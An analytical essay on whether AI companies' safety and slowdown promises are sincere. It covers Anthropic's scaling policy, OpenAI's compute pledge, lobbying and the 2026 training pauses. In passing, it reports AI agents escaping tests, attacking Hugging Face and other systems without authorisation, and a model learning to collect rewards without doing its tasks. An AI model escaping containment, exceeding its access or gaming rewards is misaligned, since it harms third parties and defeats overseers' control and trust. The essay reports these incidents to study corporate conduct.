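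Karnofsky adds that the leading company is best placed to propose a truce, much as a winning chess player can credibly offer a draw. If the leader pauses first, the others may lose interest in an agreement because they think they can win. On this view, a careful company should keep up with the race partly to help end it. The argument is plausible, but an insincere company could use it at any time to justify carrying on.

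He did not name the companies he had in mind, so outsiders can't check his claim. Since then, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken in favour of slowing down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces are pushing for faster progress. The two companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and also face a third company that doesn't want any agreement.

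An offer to slow down if a rival does too could help show whether that rival fears the danger. A rival that does would have a reason to accept if it could check that the company was keeping its word, while one that doesn't would refuse. Anthropic's appendix comes close to making such an offer, but Anthropic will delay only after all its close rivals have shown that they can contain the risk. It therefore promises nothing to a rival that is willing to slow down but has not yet solved the safety problem.

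## Whether the announcements were meant

A company that puts off a slowdown can blame its rivals whether or not it ever intended to slow down. The cheap-talk explanation is that the company announced the slowdown to win approval, without intending to carry it out. Outsiders can't see intentions, but a company that plans to break a promise has reasons to word it, budget for it and defend it differently from one that plans to keep it.

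### The price of an empty promise

In the first section's example, the insincere company gains 7 and loses 8 from a slowdown, so keeping its promise would leave it worse off by 1. Suppose that breaking the promise brings a penalty F, such as bad publicity or staff resignations, but only if somebody notices. If the probability of that is d, the company will break the promise when the expected penalty, dF, is below 1. The promise may also never come due. If r is the chance that it does, the company benefits from the announcement whenever the resulting approval is worth more than the smaller of r × dF and r × 1.

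With F = 2 and d = 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.8. Keeping the promise would mean losing 1, so the company will break it. If r is 0.5, the company loses 0.4 on average by making the announcement. If outside auditors raise d to 0.8, the expected penalty becomes 1.6, and the company would rather keep the promise. Its average loss from the announcement is then 0.5, only 0.1 more than before. In this example, audits make the company keep its promise but do little to discourage insincere promises.

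An insincere company wants r, d and F to be low. It will choose distant thresholds, vague terms and a text it can easily amend. It won't budget for something it doesn't plan to do. It will neglect duties already due if nobody can check them, and it will oppose, preferably in private, laws that would enforce its promise.

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, listed it as an advantage that the strictest conditions were far off, because companies and governments are "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". This is close to a description of present bias, and Hubinger was counting on it to get promises made. It doesn't show that anyone who made such a promise was insincere, but an insincere promise is also easier to make when it won't require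 any sacrifice for years.

The duties a company neglects are a more useful sign. A present-biased company skimps on duties that are burdensome now, whether or not anyone is watching, while an insincere one skimps on duties that nobody can check, even if they are easy.

### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met, and zero for the others.

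Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

Signing early may have had little to do with the difference. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most powerful models, and averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. The companies that did well were large developers of leading models. They have more staff to write safety reports, and more people ask them for these reports.

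| Commitment or indicator | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies | It doubles as advertising |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% on average | Half the companies make no such models and passed automatically |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average | Companies have good reason to publicise these |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average, and 0% for 11 companies | Publishing details could help thieves |
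| Giving trust and safety teams real power | Google and Inflection only | The wording is very broad |

(The body of the paper gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but the individual scores it describes average about 17%, the figure in the abstract.)

Companies scored higher on commitments the public could see them keep, as cheap talk predicts, but part of this pattern comes from the method, which counts only what companies publish. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The low score for rewards is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know about it.

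The terms were vague. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the wording. However, the White House put its name to that wording too, so the vagueness is weak evidence about the companies' intentions. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

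Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2026, a broader assessment in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers used mostly public material and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds.

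The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. A more basic limitation here is that the grades mostly measure how careful a company is, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing can get the same F as one that lied.

### A fifth of the computing power

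In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise is a good test of sincerity because it gave a specific figure and required OpenAI to commit resources from the start, although it was not a promise to slow down later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the work of the team that was promised this computing power. They said OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20%, and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024, ten months after the promise, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

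According to one of the six, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. At a steady 5% a year, the team would have received only about 4% by the time it was disbanded, so on that reading, receiving far less than 20% did not break the promise. Disbanding the team with more than three years left is much harder to defend, although OpenAI could in principle have spent the rest on the same research elsewhere.

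The best evidence that OpenAI did not mean its promise to hand over a fifth of its chips is that it reportedly never defined how many chips that was. Anyone planning to keep the promise would have needed to know how many to set aside each quarter. But only one anonymous source reported that the definition was missing.

Present bias explains the rest of what happened about as well. Product teams could use the chips immediately, whereas the benefits of the research were years away, and OpenAI reconsidered the allocation every quarter. A procrastinator would also choose the third way of calculating the 20%, in which most of the chips arrive in the fourth year.

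Power inside the company mattered too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, had voted to fire him and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had struggled to get chips from the beginning. If the five are right, some of OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it in July, then lost the power to keep it in November.

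Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, and the highest score overall. They had excluded press reports and leaks, which was fair to the companies but meant their method could not detect a broken promise of this kind.

### Private notes and sworn testimony

A lawsuit can bring out what people wrote when they did not expect an audience. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case made public some private notes by Greg Brockman, the company's president. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that OpenAI's leaders could not say they were committed to remaining a non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.)

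*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote this after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the judge, who found that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and says that Brockman was considering a set of conditions from Musk, and turned them down because he might not be able to honour them. If so, the notes show Brockman refusing to make an insincere promise. Musk lost the case in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

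Either way, the notes concern OpenAI's legal form and were written nearly six years before the promises discussed here. The testimony about safety reviews is more relevant. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

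Such a safety review is already required, probably far less burdensome than a pause, and hidden from outsiders, so an insincere company would be expected to neglect it. But this was one incident, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board that fired Altman, as saying that its members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her testimony supports a general suspicion of Altman but doesn't show what he intended by any particular safety promise. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document", even on the questions the jury had to decide.

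### What the companies asked lawmakers for

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to grant and withdraw licences for the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

A sincere person could have made both statements. Between them, DeepSeek released R1 and the government changed, and somebody who wanted a narrow licence in 2023 might have feared a broad one in 2025. But the second statement shows that a regulator could not have relied on the first, whether or not Altman meant it.

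The two companies with the most detailed promises took different positions on actual laws:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Asked officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves; signed the EU's voluntary code in 2025 | Signed the code in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it |
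| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Endorsed it |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws, 2025 | Asked the White House for it | Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |

OpenAI's request to the EU comes closest to private opposition, because the public learned of it only when *TIME* obtained the document in 2023. It is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because OpenAI could consistently want light rules for the models of 2022 and strict rules for the much more capable models that Altman later proposed licensing.

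SB 1047 was a better test. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, follow them and test for catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said large developers had already committed to doing what it would require. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An insincere company would oppose such a bill, but so might a sincere one that feared lawsuits over honest mistakes or, as OpenAI argued, wanted a single federal law instead of fifty state laws. OpenAI's reason is less convincing because Altman spoke against federal approval nine months later.

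Anthropic's record fits cheap talk less well, but it still gives some reason for doubt. Before it came to view SB 1047 favorably, it asked lawmakers to limit the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. That power is the most important part of enforcement when a promise is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It allows fines if they don't, so it raises both d and F. But a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and gives its reasons. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the next month. That timing fits cheap talk, in which a company withdraws a promise once somebody can enforce it. But Karnofsky had begun campaigning for the change seven months before the bill became law,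 and Anthropic had publicly supported the bill. A company that feared being held to its promise would have done better to oppose it.

### One policy, several readings

The argument over Anthropic's policy is partly about whether it ever promised the kind of pause people thought it did. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Karnofsky replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

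The documents from 2023 partly support each reading. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the outline that Karnofsky helped with, says that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks. It also contains the escape clause that lets companies continue if their rivals do. But a company using that clause has to admit that its own work is no longer safe, and an insincere company would be unlikely to choose a clause that required this admission.

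But the outline also includes the question of whether a developer is prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly enough, and the suggestion that a company might commit to an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Hubinger went further that October and described a future in which companies would be "blocked on scaling" until they could understand their models well enough to show they were safe. In an online debate the same autumn, he wrote that there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements alone would make Anthropic pause. He suggested that people bet on it, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had regarded the promise as empty, and somebody set up a prediction market.

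Critics saw the weakness at the time. One pointed out in that debate that the security requirements were a list of things Anthropic could do whenever it liked, so they might never force it to stop. Another, replying to Hubinger's essay, complained that companies could break their commitments if they feared losing to a less careful competitor. Readers who followed these debates were warned, but most policymakers and job applicants did not follow them.

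Karnofsky says the policies were supposed to work without ironclad commitments. A company would try hard to meet a standard it had set in public because falling short would be embarrassing, and lawmakers could later turn common practice into law. That embarrassment corresponds to F in the model. So he could sincerely have wanted companies to adopt such policies without expecting any of them to pause for long.

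The designer of a policy may see it as a demanding target, an executive as a rule the company can revise, and an employee as a binding commitment. All three can sincerely praise the same document. The company then gets approval from people who believe the strictest reading, while its leaders feel bound only by the loosest, so the result is much like cheap talk.

The text favours the employee's reading. Its narrow exception for extreme emergencies would have had little point if Anthropic could drop the whole commitment whenever its leaders thought best. Hubinger later distinguished whether the policy stated clear conditions for a pause from whether Anthropic might one day change them, and said he had defended the policy only on the first point. That describes his argument fairly, but people who heard that Anthropic had committed to pausing would naturally have assumed that the conditions would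 still be in place when a model met them.

Whether a misunderstanding is innocent depends partly on how a company responds when it learns of it. METR edited its outline within a month, after readers worried that people would take such policies as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic had less incentive to correct readers, because the strict reading earned it goodwill. When it wrote to the British government, it singled out the pause commitment and did not mention that its leaders might reconsider.

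Habryka's evidence is also limited, because he was recalling private conversations and had favoured a direct slowdown over policies like Anthropic's from the start. Others have said that people chose jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in these complaints, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Emails or job offers from 2023 and 2024 could settle much of this. It is harder to establish what Anthropic's executives believed when they approved the policy, because neither Karnofsky nor Hubinger can speak for them.

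### Meaning it and failing

A promise broken because of present bias looks the same as one that was never sincere, so the number of promises a company breaks is a poor measure of whether it meant them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all promises are insincere, and that companies break 90% of the insincere ones and 60% of the sincere ones, the latter because of present bias, competition or new information. Out of 100 promises, companies then break 45 insincere and 30 sincere ones. An outsider who sees a broken promise should raise the probability that it was insincere only from 50% to 60%. If present bias is so common that companies break 90% of their sincere promises too, a broken promise tells the outsider nothing about whether it was sincere.

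Other evidence can be much more informative. If companies fail to define what they promised in 75% of insincere cases and 25% of sincere ones, an outsider who sees a promise that is both broken and undefined should put the probability of insincerity at 82%. OpenAI's 20% pledge is such a case if the anonymous source is right about the missing definition.

Now suppose that a company drops one promise after carrying out another, expensive one, and that this happens in 20% of insincere cases and 60% of sincere ones. The probability of insincerity then falls to 33%. Anthropic is closer to this second case, because its ASL-3 safeguards, even with the relaxed rule on insiders, took more work than a company would do just to win praise. The safeguards are good evidence that Anthropic meant the part of its policy it could carry out while still building models, but weaker evidence that it meant the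 pause, which would have required it to stop building them.

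## Cases in which companies did slow down

Explaining why companies break promises requires looking at the promises they kept as well. If competition was just as fierce when companies kept their promises, it does not explain why they broke others. Broken promises also get more attention than kept ones, so companies may look less reliable than they are.

A slowdown means that none of β, κ and p was too small, whereas a retreat leaves open which of them was. In the first section's example, where p is 0.10, an actor that slows down must have a β × κ above 0.8. Since neither β nor κ can be more than 1, each must also be above 0.8.

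The explanations also imply slowdowns at different times. Companies that revise their beliefs in response to news should slow down when the news is alarming. Companies held back by a race should slow down only when their rivals do or when they have a wide lead. A strongly present-biased company should rarely give up anything immediately unless somebody forces it to, and an insincere one should choose slowdowns that require it to give up little.

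| Slowdown | Trigger | Known cost | Duration | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Tests could no longer rule out the danger | Work by many departments | Still in force in 2026 | OpenAI announced similar plans in June |
| Anthropic's overhaul of training and security, April 2026 | Weaknesses it had found itself | About 150 engineers moved, most new features on hold | A month for training, longer for security | No known pause |
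| OpenAI's first training pause, July 2026 | Its agents attacked another company | "Great cost", by its own account | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Anthropic paused its riskier training |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Another escape | Not published | At most 11 days | Anthropic had resumed most of its training |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | Over 100 technical staff moved | At least six weeks | OpenAI had resumed training |

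### Safeguards as the price of a release

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people build weapons of mass destruction. This was somewhat worrying news, so the timing fits a change in beliefs. Anthropic also acted shortly before its main rival, OpenAI, which set out its own plans for stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

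The safeguards were a real burden, but Anthropic's acceptance of them is poor evidence about β, because its policy made them a condition of releasing the model. Suppose the safeguards were a burden of 8 and the release brought a benefit of 20 within weeks. A company that felt bound by its policy would accept the burden even if it cared nothing about the more distant future. The case is, however, good evidence that the promise had some influence inside Anthropic.

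### The pauses of summer 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had escaped from a test and were attacking Hugging Face. The company paused training for two weeks later that month, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

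OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who thought the computing power for investigating the attack had cost between $4 million and $15 million. That range excludes the engineers' work and the lost research time, which probably mattered more.

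On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini points out that OpenAI had committed in its own framework to pausing development at that level. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the company had begun releasing the model. OpenAI therefore kept at least part of an if-then commitment when it applied, pausing some of the work for about a month.

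On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI had also shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training.

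On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had since resumed most of it.

Changed beliefs explain these pauses well. Both companies stopped after an alarm and restarted as they fixed the faults, and OpenAI stopped again after the next alarm. The dates are also consistent with competition, because the two rivals slowed down at about the same time. Axios reported that Altman had spoken publicly about OpenAI's pause around the end of July, so Anthropic may have known it would not be slowing down alone.

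But the pauses are a poor test of race pressure. When a company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, a pause stops them whatever rivals do, so κ is close to 1. The pauses are also a poor test of present bias, because the next attack could have come within days, and even a strongly biased company would give nearly full weight to a danger that close.

Nobody seems to have compelled OpenAI to pause. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. Congress was applying pressure, and lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). TechSpot asked how much a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced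 the slowdown. Sanders made the threat in a post on 10 August, so it cannot have caused a pause that began in July, but it may have affected what OpenAI announced on 18 August.

### A petition to slow down later

Employees of the leading companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* petition on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

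The petition asked governments to make it possible to slow down later. It set no date or threshold and obliged no signatory to stop anything, so it was not itself a slowdown. Both a present-biased company and an insincere one could endorse it.

The signatories wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Despite this pressure, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks at about that time. But the petition was about slowing a whole field that might soon automate its own research, which could take much longer and cost much more.

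Nolan quotes two people who welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted more. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, suggested that next time companies should slow down "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions". If a company slows down only after an accident, others can't tell what it would do before one.

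### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before the July incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. By April the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and it stopped changing them for about a month while it rebuilt its system. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

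That same month Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and took some researchers off training. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams did not return to their old work until early summer, after meeting strict conditions.

This case counts against the idea that companies slow down only after a public accident or when somebody forces them. It also counts a little against the idea that their promises are insincere, since moving 150 engineers is a lot to do just for praise. However, Anthropic gave this account in August, when it had accidents to explain and good reason to appear careful.

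The repairs were also useful to Anthropic. Faulty training tasks produce models that cheat, which customers dislike, and weak security could let a rival steal the company's most valuable property. A company could make these repairs for commercial reasons without weighing the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders.

### Six weeks in November

Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to what Roon had asked for. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that it was not responding to an incident or a credible suspicion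 of one.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety and security work. Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

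Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or put Anthropic six weeks behind if it was level with its rivals. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so on those tasks a six-week delay would give up progress that would have taken about twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

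Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He notes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

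Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company could lose six weeks of sales of a better model even if dangerous AI arrived only a few days later. The delay is also supposed to make the next model safer, which a count of days doesn't measure. But if continuing research lets Anthropic catch up almost completely, its lead may shrink by much less than six weeks. In that case, Amodei's comparison with the gap between companies exaggerates what Anthropic gave up.

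Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using such a public statement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to employees', and they might be able to find out whether the company had been ready to start in November. That would be better evidence than an argument about motives.

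Other critics accept that the delay was real but think it was too short. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that careful companies can build it safely.

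Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei hopes a leading company will pull the others toward safer practices, but admits being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the practices Anthropic is pulling them toward are still badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify the extra speed.

### Costs now and costs later

Present bias leads people to put off immediate sacrifices, but the largest loss from the delay may not be immediate. Anthropic would lose most of the revenue months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. In November, not starting a huge training run could free computers for other work. Moving more than 100 people and holding back finished models were more immediate sacrifices, so they are better evidence against a strong present bias than the delay itself.

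Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Unlike the training delay, this wait is a deferred slowdown, because it has no effect until Anthropic has trained such a model.

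| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the rapid phase of AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei recommends for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that those for the longer wait are very uncertain. On these figures, the promised wait would do far more than the delay Anthropic has already begun. A present-biased company would choose exactly this combination, but an unbiased company would also have to put off the 14-day wait, because the model it applies to does not exist yet. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, which will make it easy to drop if a rival is close behind by then.

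### How much the explanations have to give up

How much a slowdown reveals depends on the circumstances. The table uses the earlier example, with a loss of 100, and assumes rivals do not reduce the benefit (κ = 1).

| Circumstances | A slowdown means that β was above |
|---|---|
| Cost of 8, probability of disaster 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the slowdown earns immediate approval worth 3 | 0.50 |
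| The same as the first row, but an incident has raised the probability to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same as the first row, but the cost is only 1 | 0.10 |

The summer's pauses resemble the third row. The November delay could belong in the first, second or fourth, depending on whether Amodei or his critics are right about what it cost Anthropic and how much the company gained by announcing it. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement but does not say why. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

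The claim that no company can slow down unless its rivals do is hard to defend after November. OpenAI had resumed training eight weeks before the announcement, and Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently. The evidence still fits a weaker version of the claim, in which companies slow down for as long as their lead allows. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had set it back by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up, and that Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, Anthropic had more room than usual to slow down.

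Insincere promises don't easily explain the order of events, because an insincere company promises more than it does. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February and then delayed a model in November, although neither of the conditions under which its new policy promised a delay clearly held. This fits Karnofsky's account, in which the objection was to promising a pause in advance. The delay is consistent with a company that likes gestures requiring little sacrifice, but less consistent with one that never accepts any sacrifice.

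This evidence weakens the changed-beliefs explanation the least. If Amodei's account is right, the November delay rules out the claim that companies slow down only after an accident. But Anthropic could have become more worried without any new incident, because METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress only weeks earlier and the summer's attacks were still recent.

Strong present bias is harder to judge. A company with a β of 0.2 would not have given up 8 in November to avoid an expected loss of 10 later, even with approval worth 3, but it would have given up 1. How much present bias the case can rule out therefore depends on whether Anthropic gave up six weeks or a few days, which is disputed.

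All the pauses in training lasted days or weeks, but security against state attackers, which Anthropic gave up in February, might have required a pause of years. A company with a moderate present bias or a short lead over its competitors might manage a six-week pause and still abandon one that had to last years.

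## Tests that would separate the explanations

During the companies' pauses in 2026, the danger, the cost and the rivals' behaviour all changed together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. An experimenter can change one while holding the others constant. Economists have done this with students, Nigerian villagers and people paid to transcribe text, and parts of their method would work on a company or a government.

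### The same question on two dates

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had first-year economics students in Vancouver choose between $100 on one date and some other amount, from $99 to $110, a week later. The smallest later amount a student would wait for shows how impatient that student is. Halevy measured it three times:

- **Immediate answer**: in week 0, for a payment that day or a week later.
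- **Advance answer**: also in week 0, for a payment in week 4 or week 5.
- **Final answer**: in week 4, for those same two dates, when the earlier payment had become immediate.

The payments were real, although for most students they came from a $10 version of the same choices. If a student is present-biased and nothing else changes, the advance answer will be patient, and the immediate and final answers will be equally impatient. In Millner and Heal's terms, a student is stationary if the immediate and advance answers match, time-consistent if the advance and final answers match, and time-invariant if the immediate and final answers match.

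| Which answers matched | Students, main experiment | Students, second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Immediate and final only | 12, of whom 3 were present-biased | 6, of whom 5 were present-biased |
| Immediate and advance only | 25 | 12 |
| Advance and final only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment gave exactly the answers that present bias alone would produce. Some of the 24 students whose answers all differed may also have been present-biased, if something else in their lives changed too.

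Of the 61 students who were inconsistent over time, 25 (41%) had looked stationary in week 0, meaning that they treated near and distant dates alike. The share is about half if one ignores differences of a dollar. A researcher who questioned these students only in week 0 would have had no sign that they would change their choices. Another 15 students treated near and distant dates differently in week 0 but then kept to their plans.

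In the main experiment, students knew they would choose again and that either choice might count, so some may have repeated their earlier choice to reduce their risk. Halevy checked this with the second version, in which he told students only that there would be a second part and paid them according to their final answers. They were consistent nearly as often, 42% of the time compared with 48% in the main experiment.

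A shortage of cash may explain many of the changes, because someone who can't pay the rent in week 4 will want the money that week even without present bias. In the main experiment, 25 students chose an immediate $100 over every later amount, up to $110, at least once. This group included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient as the date arrived.

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, used a similar design in rural Nigeria. Each of 240 participants divided vouchers between an earlier and a later date, and did so again two months later. About 43% changed their allocation for the same pair of dates, but only 24% also treated near and distant dates differently at the start, as a present-biased person would. In nearly half of this smaller group, one of these two differences pointed toward present bias and the other away from it. According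 to the study's detailed financial data, participants who changed their allocation but had treated near and distant dates alike at the start had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth between the two rounds.

If an AI company promises a slowdown when investors are generous and drops the promise when it urgently needs to raise money, its managers may look present-biased even if only its finances have changed. To tell the difference, one would need to know whether the company would have agreed to an immediate slowdown on the day it made the promise.

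### Work now, wages later

The 2015 work experiment from the section on theory had a companion in which people chose between sums of money. The working paper, *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), reported very little inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. Halevy doubts the comparison because participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. Strack and Taubinsky suggest another possible reason for the difference: the value of money to a person may vary less from week to week than the burden of work. A slowdown involves both lost revenue and extra work for engineers, so a company might be more biased about one than the other.

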